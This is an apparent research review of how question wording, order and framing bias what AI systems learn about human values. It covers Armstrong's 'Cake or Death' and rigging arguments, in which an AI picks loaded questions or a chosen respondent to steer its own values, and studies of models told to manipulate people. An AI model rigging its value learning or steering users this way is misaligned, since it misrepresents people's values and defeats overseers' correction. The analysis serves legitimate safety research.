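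Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that before an AI can follow people's values, its designers must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't make these decisions by consulting people's values, because the result would depend on the same decisions. Armstrong's original scheme still leaves designers with a choice, even though the AI estimates the answer to every possible short question. They have to weight the different versions of a question, and giving one a weight of zero has the same effect as never asking it. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong similarly says that whether a person's drunk behaviour reveals their true values is partly up to them, and that they will probably decide while sober.

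The conclusion follows, but "influence" could mean anything from changing the outcome in a few close cases to determining the whole result. How much influence the writer has depends on how many answers shift, how well the writer can predict the shifts, and whether those answers affect the final decision.

### How two answers can change the top choice

Suppose someone asks an AI to spend their estate according to their values. The money could go to a hospital, a campaign against factory farming, or a project to protect people who will live centuries from now. The AI asks about ten moral issues. On eight of them, the person gives the same answer however the AI words the question. Based on those eight answers, the hospital gets 4.0 points, the campaign 3.8 and the project 3.5.

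The other two answers depend on how the questions are worded. Plain wordings add no points to either the campaign or the project. A sympathetically worded question about how wrong factory farming is adds 0.4 points to the campaign, and one about how much distant generations matter adds 0.6 points to the project.

| Wording on farming | Wording on future people | Hospital | Campaign | Project | Ranked first |
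|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | Hospital |
| Sympathetic | Plain | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 | Campaign |
| Plain | Sympathetic | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | Project |
| Sympathetic | Sympathetic | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | Campaign |

Whoever picks the two wordings can put any of the three options first, even though 80% of the person's answers never change.

More generally, suppose that option A leads option B by G points under the current wordings. For each issue k, let d(k) be the most that a different wording could improve B's score relative to A's. The writer can move B ahead of A if

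Σ d(k) > G.

If the hospital had led by two points, no choice of wording in this example would have mattered. The writer can also make an option win only if it already does fairly well. An option that scored only 1 point on the eight stable answers would come last in every row of the table.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because options with similar scores can have very different effects. The options here benefit hospital patients, farm animals and people not yet born. An AI that compared thousands of plans would also probably find many with scores close to the highest, so near-ties could be common.

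### Careless writers and interested writers

A writer can slant a question without meaning to. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) raises this concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an AI's possible outputs and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. The paper distinguishes genuine preferences from preferences people construct on the spot, answers from people with no opinion, and effects of the measurement itself. Developers who do not separate these may be training an AI on answers that result from how they happened to ask.

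Slants in question wording tend to cancel out across many issues unless they are deliberate, in which case they add up. Suppose a writer wants a particular answer on each of 100 issues, and people are evenly split on every one. Suppose also that the slants of the possible wordings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, in units of Cohen's d.

| How the writer picks each wording | Average slant towards the wanted answers | Share giving the wanted answers |
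|---|---|---|
| At random | Typically within 0.03 of zero | About 49–51% |
| Best of 5 wordings | 0.35 | About 64% |
| Best of 20 wordings | 0.56 | About 71% |

These numbers are invented, and they depend on the interested writer knowing exactly how each wording affects people. In practice the writer would have to test the wordings or guess. But the comparison shows how a determined writer could exceed a modest average framing effect, by looking for a pair of wordings that shifts answers more than a typical pair does.

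Careless writers are also less random than the table assumes. Sher and McKenzie's work on the disease problem suggests that people tend to describe an option they favour in positive terms. Someone trying to write neutral questions may therefore, without noticing, choose wordings that suit their own opinions on one issue after another.

Baum lists loaded questions among the ways an AI's designers could bias the values it adopts. He uses "manipulation" broadly, for anything that changes society's combined values in a direction the person doing it wants. Teaching moral philosophy can count, and he thinks such teaching is often good. The designers therefore have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and they can't leave that judgment to the combined values.

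A writer with a stake in the answers can influence them without saying anything false. The word "handmade" was accurate in Armstrong's violin example, and both versions of the disease problem are accurate too.

Using an AI that can correct for people's framing effects would not help either. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI learning people's values will inevitably learn about their irrationalities too, and could exploit them. For example, to correct for the effect of the word "killing", an AI needs information about how far that word shifts a person's answer, and the same information could be used to produce the shift.

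### Cake or Death

In the cases so far, the question writer has wanted a particular answer for reasons unrelated to the questioning. Armstrong argues that an AI could come to want a particular answer just because it learns its values from the answers. He illustrates this in the blog post *Cake, or death!* and a later paper with a problem named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a version in which an AI thinks it equally likely that it should bake people cakes or kill them. It has the resources to bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is right without giving anything up, and it will fully adopt the answer.

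If the AI doesn't ask, it gives each goal half weight. One cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it causes three deaths. Suppose that it also uses these half weights to judge what it would do after asking. It expects to hear "cake" half the time and "death" half the time, so asking is worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.

This is less than 1.5, so the AI does not ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem, because the AI judges its future actions by values it will no longer have.

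The obvious correction is for the AI to judge each action by the values it will have at the time. One cake is then worth 1 if the programmer says "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 if the programmer says "death". Asking is now worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2,

so the AI asks. But now suppose that it knows the programmer well enough to predict the answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore avoids asking in order to stay undecided.

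The incentive can also make an AI sacrifice too much in order to ask. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, and predicted that the answer would be "cake", asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5. It would therefore give up anything worth less than 1.5 to ask.

Framing effects make the problem worse because they let the AI choose which answer it gets. Suppose the programmer would say "cake" to a plain question and "death" to a loaded one, and the AI can again produce one cake or three deaths.

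| What the AI does first | What it then produces | Worth by its values at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the plain question | One cake | 1 |
| Asks nothing | Three deaths | 1.5 |
| Asks the loaded question | Three deaths | 3 |

The AI does best by asking the loaded question. It starts out with no preference for death over cake, and it prefers the answer "death" only because deaths are easier for it to produce. If it assumed that people always answer rationally, it might not treat the two answers as conflicting. It could conclude that the programmer values cake in a world where someone asks the plain question and death in a world where someone asks the loaded one.

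Armstrong mentions trolley cases as a realistic way for the question writer to choose the answers. An AI meant to generalise from simple examples could steer towards a particular general principle by picking a case that led to it.

The AI in the example changes its values only when it hears an answer, so predicting that the programmer would say "cake" does not change them. Readers of the original post objected that an AI that knows this already knows enough to value cake, and they are right about what a sensible AI would do. The problem therefore comes from a particular kind of learning rule. Designers could choose a different one, but they might not notice the need to, since the faulty rule sounds reasonable. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces his later work on the subject, Armstrong warns that even starting with a probability for each set of values and updating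 it on evidence can leave room for manipulation.

### When can an AI rig what it learns?

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a more general account of the problem. They call a learning process riggable if the AI's own actions can change which values it should expect to end up with. Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who settles the matter by asking one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 points to someone who wants to be a banker, and success as a doctor is worth 1 point to someone who wants to be a doctor. Whether the child can rig the result depends on what the parents would say:

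- If the parents are certain to agree, the child learns the same thing from either of them.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, and the child can't tell which, asking one is no better than asking the other.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

If someone gives the same answer to every version of a question, an AI can't change the answer by choosing the version, just as a child can't by choosing which parent to ask when both agree. An AI can rig a question only if the person's answer depends on the version and the AI can predict how. An AI that knows little about how wording affects someone would have little opportunity to do this, but the opportunity would grow as it learned more about the person.

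An AI in the child's position may even do something that is worse by every set of values it is considering. Suppose the child loses 2 points by asking the mother, whichever career it ends up in. Asking the father is then better by a banker's values (10 points instead of 8) and by a doctor's values (1 point instead of −1). But asking the father gives the child a doctor's values and a score of 1, while asking the mother gives it a banker's values and a score of 8, so the child gives up the 2 points and asks the mother.

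Armstrong and colleagues also describe an AI that manipulates the process without changing the probability of either set of values. The AI is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Normally it would want its own side to win, but before the toss it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. The chance that it will want white to win is 50% either way, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so it makes the change. Questions that favour neither answer on average could have the same weakness if the AI can arrange to hear each answer when that answer is easiest to act on.

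Choosing whom to ask offers even more control than choosing the words. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, Armstrong imagines 100 people called Harry who would answer "cake" and one called Gertrude who would answer "death". An AI that picked someone at random would get "death" about 1% of the time, but an AI that wanted that answer could ask Gertrude. The AI is also responsible for creating the next 1,000 people, and could make them all like her. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gives users access if they enter the right password. If the bot does better when more users get in, it has a reason to tell them the password.

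These arguments apply to an AI that acts on its values while still learning them, and that judges its success by whatever values it ends up with. An AI that only recorded answers for someone else to use would have no such reason to slant its questions. Armstrong and colleagues note that developers usually separate learning what to aim for from the later stage of training the AI to achieve it. They simulated the career example with simple learning programs, but the argument about rigging is mainly mathematical and does not rest on evidence that any deployed AI has done it.

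### Choosing a question to change what an AI learns

The experiments on deliberate steering test parts of the argument in people. Chan and colleagues, discussed below, used moral questions, but the other experiments show only that someone can steer choices or opinions of some kind.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, come closest to testing how the wording of a question affects the goals an AI learns from the answers. Their participants compared routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. An AI can learn the game's goals from such comparisons, but its designers have to assume how people judge a route, which might be by the points it has earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to make people's answers fit whichever assumption the designers had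 chosen.

In one experiment, only the question differed between three groups of nine people. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the second group saw a question about immediate outcomes, and the third saw one about good decision-making. Asking about outcomes made answers fit the points-based model slightly but significantly better. Asking about decision-making also moved answers in the intended direction, but the shift was small enough that it could be due to chance.

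The statistical test seems to have treated each comparison as separate evidence, although each group's comparisons came from only nine people, so the result is less certain than it looks. A follow-up with ten people per group used a version of the game that involved luck. Neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction. One was meant to make people judge a route by how far it had improved the vehicle's prospects, but it significantly increased the fit with the model based on good decisions, so a writer who wants particular answers can change people's answers without getting the ones they wanted.

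All the participants had learned the same scoring rules, so the wording could change their answers without changing their goals. The wording also affected what the AI learned. In the first experiment, the AI learned to play almost perfectly more often from the data for either reworded question than from the control group's data. In the follow-up, one reworded question helped and the other had mixed results.

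Wording was also the weakest of the methods that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried. Showing people each route's score, or training them to judge routes in a particular way, had clearer effects in the same game. Participants were judging routes by rules they had just learned, so we can't infer from the experiment how easily a writer could steer people's views about right and wrong.

### Telling people what they value

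Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave participants a moral problem in which they chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient would live longer with it, and the other had more dependent children. Some participants first saw a statement about their own values, supposedly produced by an AI, but the researchers had assigned the statements at random.

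In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read a statement that they cared a lot about life expectancy or about dependents, and then made the same choices again. The statements had no detectable effect. Chan and colleagues suspected that people had already settled on a rule by then, so in the next two studies they showed the statement before participants made any choices. The 322 people in the second study and the 369 in the third first answered some questions that could plausibly have been the basis for the statement.

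| What people read about themselves | Chose the longer-lived patient, second study | Chose the longer-lived patient, third study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 40% |
| An AI found that they care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| An AI found that they care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists found that they care more about life expectancy | Not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists found that they care more about dependents | Not tested | 42% |

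Only the supposed psychologists' statement about life expectancy had a clear effect, raising the figure by 20 points. The AI's version raised it by 11 points in one study and 5 in the other, but neither result quite ruled out chance. The two control groups also differed by 5 points, so a difference of that size is weak evidence of an effect. The statements about dependents had no measurable effect.

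Chan and colleagues excluded people who couldn't remember what the statement said. This was reasonable for testing whether the statement influenced people who took it in, but the effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller. The fake AI's assessment also wasn't based on any information about the person. One based on a person's real answers might be more convincing, as the researchers suggest, and people may trust AI more or less now than in 2020.

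In the second study, some participants had to say immediately whether they agreed with the statement. Those who disagreed tended to choose against it. For example, people who denied caring more about dependents chose the patient expected to live longer 81% of the time. They may have been reacting against the AI, but a simpler explanation is that they already cared more about life expectancy and recognised that the statement was wrong about them.

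Chan and colleagues also summarise two studies of choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has altered their answers. In 2013, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and others gave people an inaccurate summary of political choices they had just made, and found that this could change their opinions. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and others found that the changes lasted longer if people had explained why they held the view falsely attributed to them. Both studies were about politics, and the influence came after people had answered the questions, when they saw their supposed answers.

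Armstrong's rule that each question must come first would exclude both kinds of false feedback if he applied it strictly. But an AI that builds a set of values from someone's answers might well show them the result and ask whether it is correct. The choice-blindness studies suggest that some people would approve a summary that misreported their values, and might even come to agree with it.

### AI systems that steer people

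In work published in 2020, researchers also trained artificial opponents to exploit the way people learn and choose. They used a neural network that modelled human choices to develop an opponent for each of three tasks, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response, and making decisions with another player. In all three, the opponent could push people's choices towards a pattern the researchers wanted. This supports the idea that a good predictive model of a person can also be used to steer them. But the tasks were not moral hypotheticals, and the opponents worked by responding to people over many rounds, which Armstrong's one-question limit would prevent.

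In an article for Bocconi University, based on research with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit, the economist Martino Banchio describes an AI assistant that helps someone choose a restaurant by asking whether they want meat or fish, then about style and budget. By choosing the questions and their order, the assistant determines which restaurants the person gets to consider. This helps the person if the assistant's goals match theirs, but can lead them away from what they want if the assistant earns money from particular restaurants.

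Banchio thinks this power is limited, because the user makes the final choice and the assistant doesn't fully know what they like. An assistant that always steered the same way would fail with many users, much as a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish puts some customers off. He argues that an assistant does better by varying its questions at random. His article is about shopping and information, not morality, and gives no experimental figures. The limit would be weaker in Armstrong's scheme, because someone answering hypotheticals may never see the choice the AI makes from their answers, and so couldn't reject it as a diner can reject a restaurant on the list.

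The largest of these experiments tested open persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either read cards that favoured one side or discussed the subject with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model for at least five exchanges. The researchers had secretly told the model which side to support. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

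The AI was most effective on investments, where both versions changed people's minds more often than the cards did. On public policy, both versions also did better than the cards and did not differ significantly from each other. Results were weaker on health, where the version told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards, but the other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen views people already held. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a writer who had learned to steer one population could not assume the same approach would work in another.

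None of this was about brief moral hypotheticals, and five exchanges are more than Armstrong would allow. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison measures how much the AI added to ordinary one-sided information. The finding about language carries over best. In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less change of opinion, though this doesn't show that they caused it. Someone who checked an AI's questions for emotive or threatening language could therefore miss much of its influence.

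## Does it help if an AI predicts the answers instead of asking?

Armstrong would have an AI predict most of a person's answers, because each real question can change the person's later answers, as in his violin example. A question the person never hears doesn't have this effect, so the AI can predict the answer to each of a thousand questions as if it were the first the person had heard that week.

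An AI could predict a person's answers in both orders, which would allow some comparisons that are impossible when asking the person. Once someone has read Push, they may judge Switch more harshly, and they can't then answer as if they hadn't read it.

Predicting a person's answer is easier if they already have one. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes answers to standard questions as "accessible but not accessed", so the AI only has to work out what the person already thinks. On a new issue, the person would construct an answer while responding, so the AI has to predict what each wording would bring to mind. If the person would say yes to one wording and no to another, an accurate AI predicts both answers, and someone still has to decide how to weight them.

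### Predicting framing effects

Language models can reproduce some framing effects, but they often get the size badly wrong. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people answer one of six classic choice problems in a conversation with a chatbot. Three of the problems tested framing:

- a version of the disease problem
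- a choice of restaurant, with distances in miles or in minutes
- a choice between driving and public transport, with or without a message about sustainability (which adds a consideration as well as changing the wording)

Before the problem, the chatbot either asked people simple questions, such as ones about their musical tastes, or made them compare several invented musicians and remember the details. Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each person's demographics and the conversation so far, and asked the models to answer as that person.

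They measured the effects with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages p and q:

h = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q.

For a given h, the gap between p and q is largest, at sin(h/2), when one is as far above 50% as the other is below it. The table gives these largest possible gaps for people and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had only a minimal instruction to act as a participant.

| Problem | Earlier conversation | Gap among people | Gap in GPT-4.1's predictions |
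|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Simple | 10 points | 77 points |
| Disease | Demanding | 36 points | 94 points |
| Restaurant | Simple | 14 points | 32 points |
| Restaurant | Demanding | 7 points | 12 points |
| Transport | Simple | 11 points | 89 points |
| Transport | Demanding | 28 points | 83 points |

The figures for people are rough because each version had only about 45 readers. But sampling error can't explain the difference on the disease problem, where even Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment found a gap of only 50 percentage points.

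Oddly, telling GPT-4.1 to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" reduced its gap on the disease problem to 34 points after a simple conversation and 39 after a demanding one. It also raised the gap on the restaurant problem to about 50 points, although people showed no reliable effect there. No single instruction made the model accurate on all the problems.

Pilli and Nallur also checked whether each model showed statistically significant biases in the same comparisons as people. With the minimal instruction, GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 of 12 comparisons, and its three errors were all biases that people had not shown. The newer GPT-5 matched them in only 4, so a more advanced model does not necessarily predict human bias better. The test is lenient, since a predicted gap of 94 points counts as a match when the real gap was 36.

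Errors of this size matter if an AI uses its predictions to correct real answers, as Armstrong suggests for the violin. Suppose 55% of people would choose the sure programme in one version of the disease problem and 45% in the other, an average of 50%. An AI that saw only the 55% and expected a gap of 77 points would conclude that nobody would choose the sure programme in the other version. It would estimate the average at about 28%, which is much further from 50% than the uncorrected 55%.

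Answers to the six problems may also be unusually easy to predict, because many of the texts in language models' training data include these problems or close variants. A model could reproduce the published result without being able to predict how people would react to a new case, such as a question about living Neanderthals, for which there is no published result.

### Predicting one person's answers

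Armstrong's method needs a particular person's answers, which are harder to predict than the average answer. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 60% of individual choices on the disease problem, 48% on the restaurant problem and 63% on the transport problem. Random guessing would get about 50% right.

The other three problems tested status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whichever option the question presents as the current arrangement. On one, about dividing a road-safety budget, the model correctly predicted 72% of choices. But about 73% of people chose an even split, so always guessing that option would have worked just as well.

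Pilli and Nallur then replaced what people had typed earlier in the conversation with random text, and the predictions were almost as accurate as before. The model evidently relied on the problem and the general structure of the conversation, and made little use of what each person had said.

A companion paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), reaches the same conclusion: the models captured people's general tendencies but not what a given person was likely to do. It uses the same 1,100 people who answered the status quo problems, so it isn't independent evidence. Its results for one of these problems, about investments, are also inconsistent. According to the text, the default made no difference, but in the table of choices, 74% chose the moderate-risk investment when it was the default and 22% when it was not.

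It is hard to predict how someone would respond to an epidemic from their taste in music. Pilli and Nallur cite work by Park and colleagues, who predicted survey answers much more successfully by giving models material from interviews with each person. An AI that had known someone for years might do better still. But to predict a person's answers to different versions of a question, the AI needs to know how far the word "killing" would sway them, and their general opinions may not reveal that.

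### Do models add shifts of their own?

A model's predictions can also shift for reasons unrelated to the person. When Pilli and Nallur gave GPT-4.1 only the choice problem, with no person to imitate, its answers still showed biases. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models amplify cognitive biases in moral decisions. Several 2026 studies examine how presentation affects models' own moral verdicts. They do not test predictions about people, but a model could easily carry the same sensitivities into its predictions.

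In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. Another model had rewritten the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the moral conflict intact.

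Trivial edits, such as a change of location, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is about what chance would produce, since the models' verdicts changed on 4–13% of posts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a third-person account looks more like a neutral report than one side of a quarrel. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted made the models blame the narrator more. This effect is harder to defend, although other people's opinions are also evidence of a sort.

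The way the researchers asked for a verdict also affected the answer. They tried two structured formats, one that asked for an explanation before the verdict and one that put the instructions in a separate message. A third, unstructured format contained only the post. The two structured formats produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time, and all three did so 35.7% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the effect for ordinary posts. The sample had equal numbers of each main verdict, including "no one at fault", which was the least stable. Another model also had to turn the unstructured replies into verdicts, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

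Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, separate framing from mere rewording by comparing each framed version with an ordinary paraphrase. Their main experiments used three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Across moral, medical, legal and personal decisions, framing reversed 28.6% of choices on average. The moral dilemmas on their own give a more mixed picture:

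| Change to the moral dilemma | Choices reversed | Reversed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the situation in terms of different values | 38% | 13% |
| Stressing short-term or long-term consequences | 16% | 14% |
| Making one option more vivid | 12% | 10% |

The percentages are averages across the three models. Only the change of values had a clearly larger effect than a paraphrase. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Hwang and colleagues consider the facts unchanged, but many readers would think the second description leaves out the harm. As with people, it is hard to distinguish a framing effect from a response to new information.

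Emotional words can have a large effect on some models' moral ratings. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to short first-person accounts, then had seven models rate each act from 1 to 7. In 4,678 situations where people's moral opinions differ, positive emotions raised the ratings of the most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The ratings of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. On a separate set of claims about what people deserve, adding an emotion led models to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases.

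Saim and Jiang found no such systematic shifts in people's ratings, so a model standing in for a person could introduce an effect that the person doesn't have. However, the emotion may be relevant to the judgement because it is the narrator's. Saim and Jiang call it paradoxical that remorse made the models rate acts as more acceptable, but many people think better of someone who regrets what they are doing.

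### Matching people's verdicts without matching their shifts

Agreement with people on ordinary versions of moral questions is not enough to choose a model as a predictor, as Sauter and Schirmer (2026) show in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to achieve some good, and wrote versions that spelled out the benefit, described the suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to favor breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

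They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted most when family was involved (12.2 points), then when suffering was vivid (10.5) and when a benefit was explicit (8.3). The explicit benefit had the largest effect on most models.

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its answers shifted in the same cases as theirs. GPT-4o-mini matched the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of change. OpenHermes, a much smaller model, matched the survey on only 35%, but its correlations were 0.52 for explicit benefits and 0.61 for vivid suffering. The human shifts are imprecise because the 132 people were spread over several versions of each dilemma, and this would weaken the correlations for every model. Even so, the comparison gives no reason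 to assume that a model that matches people's verdicts will also predict how those verdicts shift.

Averaging a model's answers can hide order effects. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity, and each pair was presented in both orders. Reversing the order changed the resulting ranking, or whether there was a consistent ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, such as two neighbouring principles swapping places. But in one comparison, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

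When Wasson and colleagues averaged the results across all the sets of questions, four of the five models had orderly and very similar rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. These rankings resembled those of most people in an earlier study, but they didn't match the rankings from the individual sets. So an AI that reported only its average predictions could make a person's values look more orderly than any of the predicted answers. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might be more consistent in normal use.

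### Consistency under reordering

Developers could train a model until its verdicts no longer changed with the order of the options. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments it preferred.

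After training, reversing the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But on 1,391 requests for everyday advice, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Ratings of the same replies by a larger model also showed a rise, of 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0). Accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

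Showing the original model four well-chosen examples had a larger effect than training. With those examples, reordering changed only 2.1% of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies.

These results come from one small model, and the two measures are not directly comparable, because accepting a framing means going along with a user's description of a situation, not changing a verdict when the wording changes. But the results are enough to show that a developer can't test a model only on the order of the options and assume it will also handle loaded descriptions well. A predictor also has to reproduce the shifts in people's answers, so its predictions should change when those answers do.

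### Errors that are hard to check

Prediction removes contamination between questions if the model starts afresh each time. If it answered a thousand questions in one conversation, its earlier answers could influence its later ones. Sauter and Schirmer avoided this by putting each dilemma in a separate session, which is impossible with a person. Contamination can still enter through the data, because the model learns about people partly from answers they gave after other questions.

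Someone also still has to choose which versions of a question to use when an AI predicts the answers. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong works through the example of an imaginary robot that has preferences about objects and where they go on a floor. Even in this example, he has to group different phrasings of the same hypothetical before combining the preferences. Grouping them is simple when the hypotheticals are about a robot sorting objects, but much harder when they include phrases like "killing one" and "saving five".

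Prediction may even make it easier to steer the result, because someone with an accurate predictor could privately try thousands of wordings and keep the ones that produced the answer they wanted. The person whose answers were being predicted would never see the questions, so they couldn't object to a loaded one.

Mistakes in the predictions are a further problem. If the prediction for version i is wrong by m(i), and that version has a weight of w(i), the combined value is wrong by

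Σ w(i) × m(i).

As with repeated questions, combining predictions tends to cancel out random errors but not shared ones. If the AI overstates support for an act by 0.2 in every version, the combined value is also 0.2 too high, however many versions there are.

Researchers can check an AI's predictions about groups by giving each version of a question to different people and comparing the results with the predictions. With an individual, they can fully check only the prediction for the version they ask first, because that question might affect the person's answers to the others. So if an AI predicts that a particular person would grant rights to Neanderthals under one wording and refuse them under another, researchers can observe only one of those answers as a first reaction. Evidence for the other has to come from other people or other questions.

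## Which safeguards limit the question writer's influence?

### Counterbalancing

Researchers usually guard against order and wording effects by counterbalancing, which means giving each version or order to an equal share of respondents. If the groups answer differently, the researchers know that the version matters and roughly how much.

Experiments that compare two versions of a question need many participants to detect a small effect. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ between versions at the usual 5% significance level requires about 3.9/δ² people per version. A gap of 28 points, like the one Klein and colleagues found for the disease problem, requires about 50 people per version, while a gap of 8 points requires about 600. A writer with a stake in the answers could therefore slant a question in many ways that a typical experiment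 would miss.

Researchers can average the answers from groups that saw the cases in different orders, but this cancels an order effect only if the orders shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. The two orders of Push and Switch don't do this. In one of Wiegmann and Waldmann's experiments, Switch scored 4.40 when it came first and 3.51 after Push. The average is about 3.96, but nothing suggests that people's real view lies halfway between the two scores, so it is better to report both.

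Counterbalancing also tests only the versions that someone has written. In Gaines's pandemic experiment, the response to the balanced version fell outside the range of responses to the one-sided versions, so a researcher who tested only the one-sided versions would have missed it. Similarly, swapping the positions of the victims in the Moral Machine would not have revealed that most people wanted cars to ignore gender. Asking people who disagree about an issue to each write a version would help, because each has a reason to include what the others leave out.

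An AI can't put one person in several groups that each get a different wording, but it can randomise the wording across issues, so that the person gets a sympathetic wording on some and an unsympathetic one on others. The slants then tend to cancel in a total over many issues, though randomising doesn't reduce the slant in the answer on any single issue.

### Showing people both wordings

Someone who sees both wordings can decide for themselves what to do if their answers conflict. But in the experiments by Frisch and by McKenzie and colleagues, many people saw nothing wrong with answering the two versions differently.

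Some respondents will make their answers match without necessarily having thought about which one is right. A person who first condemns turning the switch when it is described as "killing" may condemn it again when it is described as "saving", just to be consistent. Researchers can check for this by varying which wording comes first.

Studies that ask the same people a question in two different wordings have to allow for answers that change even when the wording doesn't. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's stability study, about 14% of judgements reversed within a week without a change in wording. If 30% reversed when the wording also changed, only about 16 percentage points could be attributed to the wording.

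Another approach is to include both descriptions in one question, so that the frames compete. In politics, rival parties usually supply the competing frames, and each tries to make its own as persuasive as possible. If a single AI writes both, it can describe one side vividly and the other weakly, and the person may still feel that they have heard both sides.

Showing both wordings also breaks Armstrong's rule that each question should come first. Showing both works best as a separate stage, after the person has given a first reaction.

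### Allowing "undecided"

People who can answer "undecided" don't have to invent a preference, and an AI can then leave the issue out of its account of their values. But the wording of the option matters, as it did for equal treatment in the Moral Machine dispute. Different numbers of people would probably choose "I don't know", "both are acceptable" and "the question has no right answer".

Some people also don't realise they are undecided, like the philosophers who wrongly thought their views on trolley cases were stable. An AI should therefore treat an issue as unsettled when a person's answers to different versions of a question conflict, even if the person never chose "undecided".

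Leaving out a question can also bias the result. In the estate example, the hospital wins if the AI drops the two questions that depend on wording, but only because dropped questions add no points to the other two options. It would be more accurate to compare the hospital's 4.0 with a range of 3.8 to 4.2 for the campaign and 3.5 to 4.1 for the project. The AI would then have to report that it can't tell which of the three the person's values favour.

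This safeguard could also remove most of the answers Armstrong wants, because one-step hypotheticals are about new issues on which a great many people may be undecided.

### Choosing each question from the earlier answers

An AI can save a person's time by choosing each question based on their earlier answers, a method computer scientists call active learning. Suppose a person would give a kidney to a childless patient instead of a parent if the childless patient would live at least 5.5 years longer. The AI starts with a possible range of 0 to 16 years for this threshold. It asks about a difference of 8 years, and the person chooses the childless patient, so the threshold must be at most 8. It then asks about 4, 6 and 5 years, and the answers narrow the range to between 5 and 6. Four questions about randomly chosen differences would typically leave a range of about 5 years.

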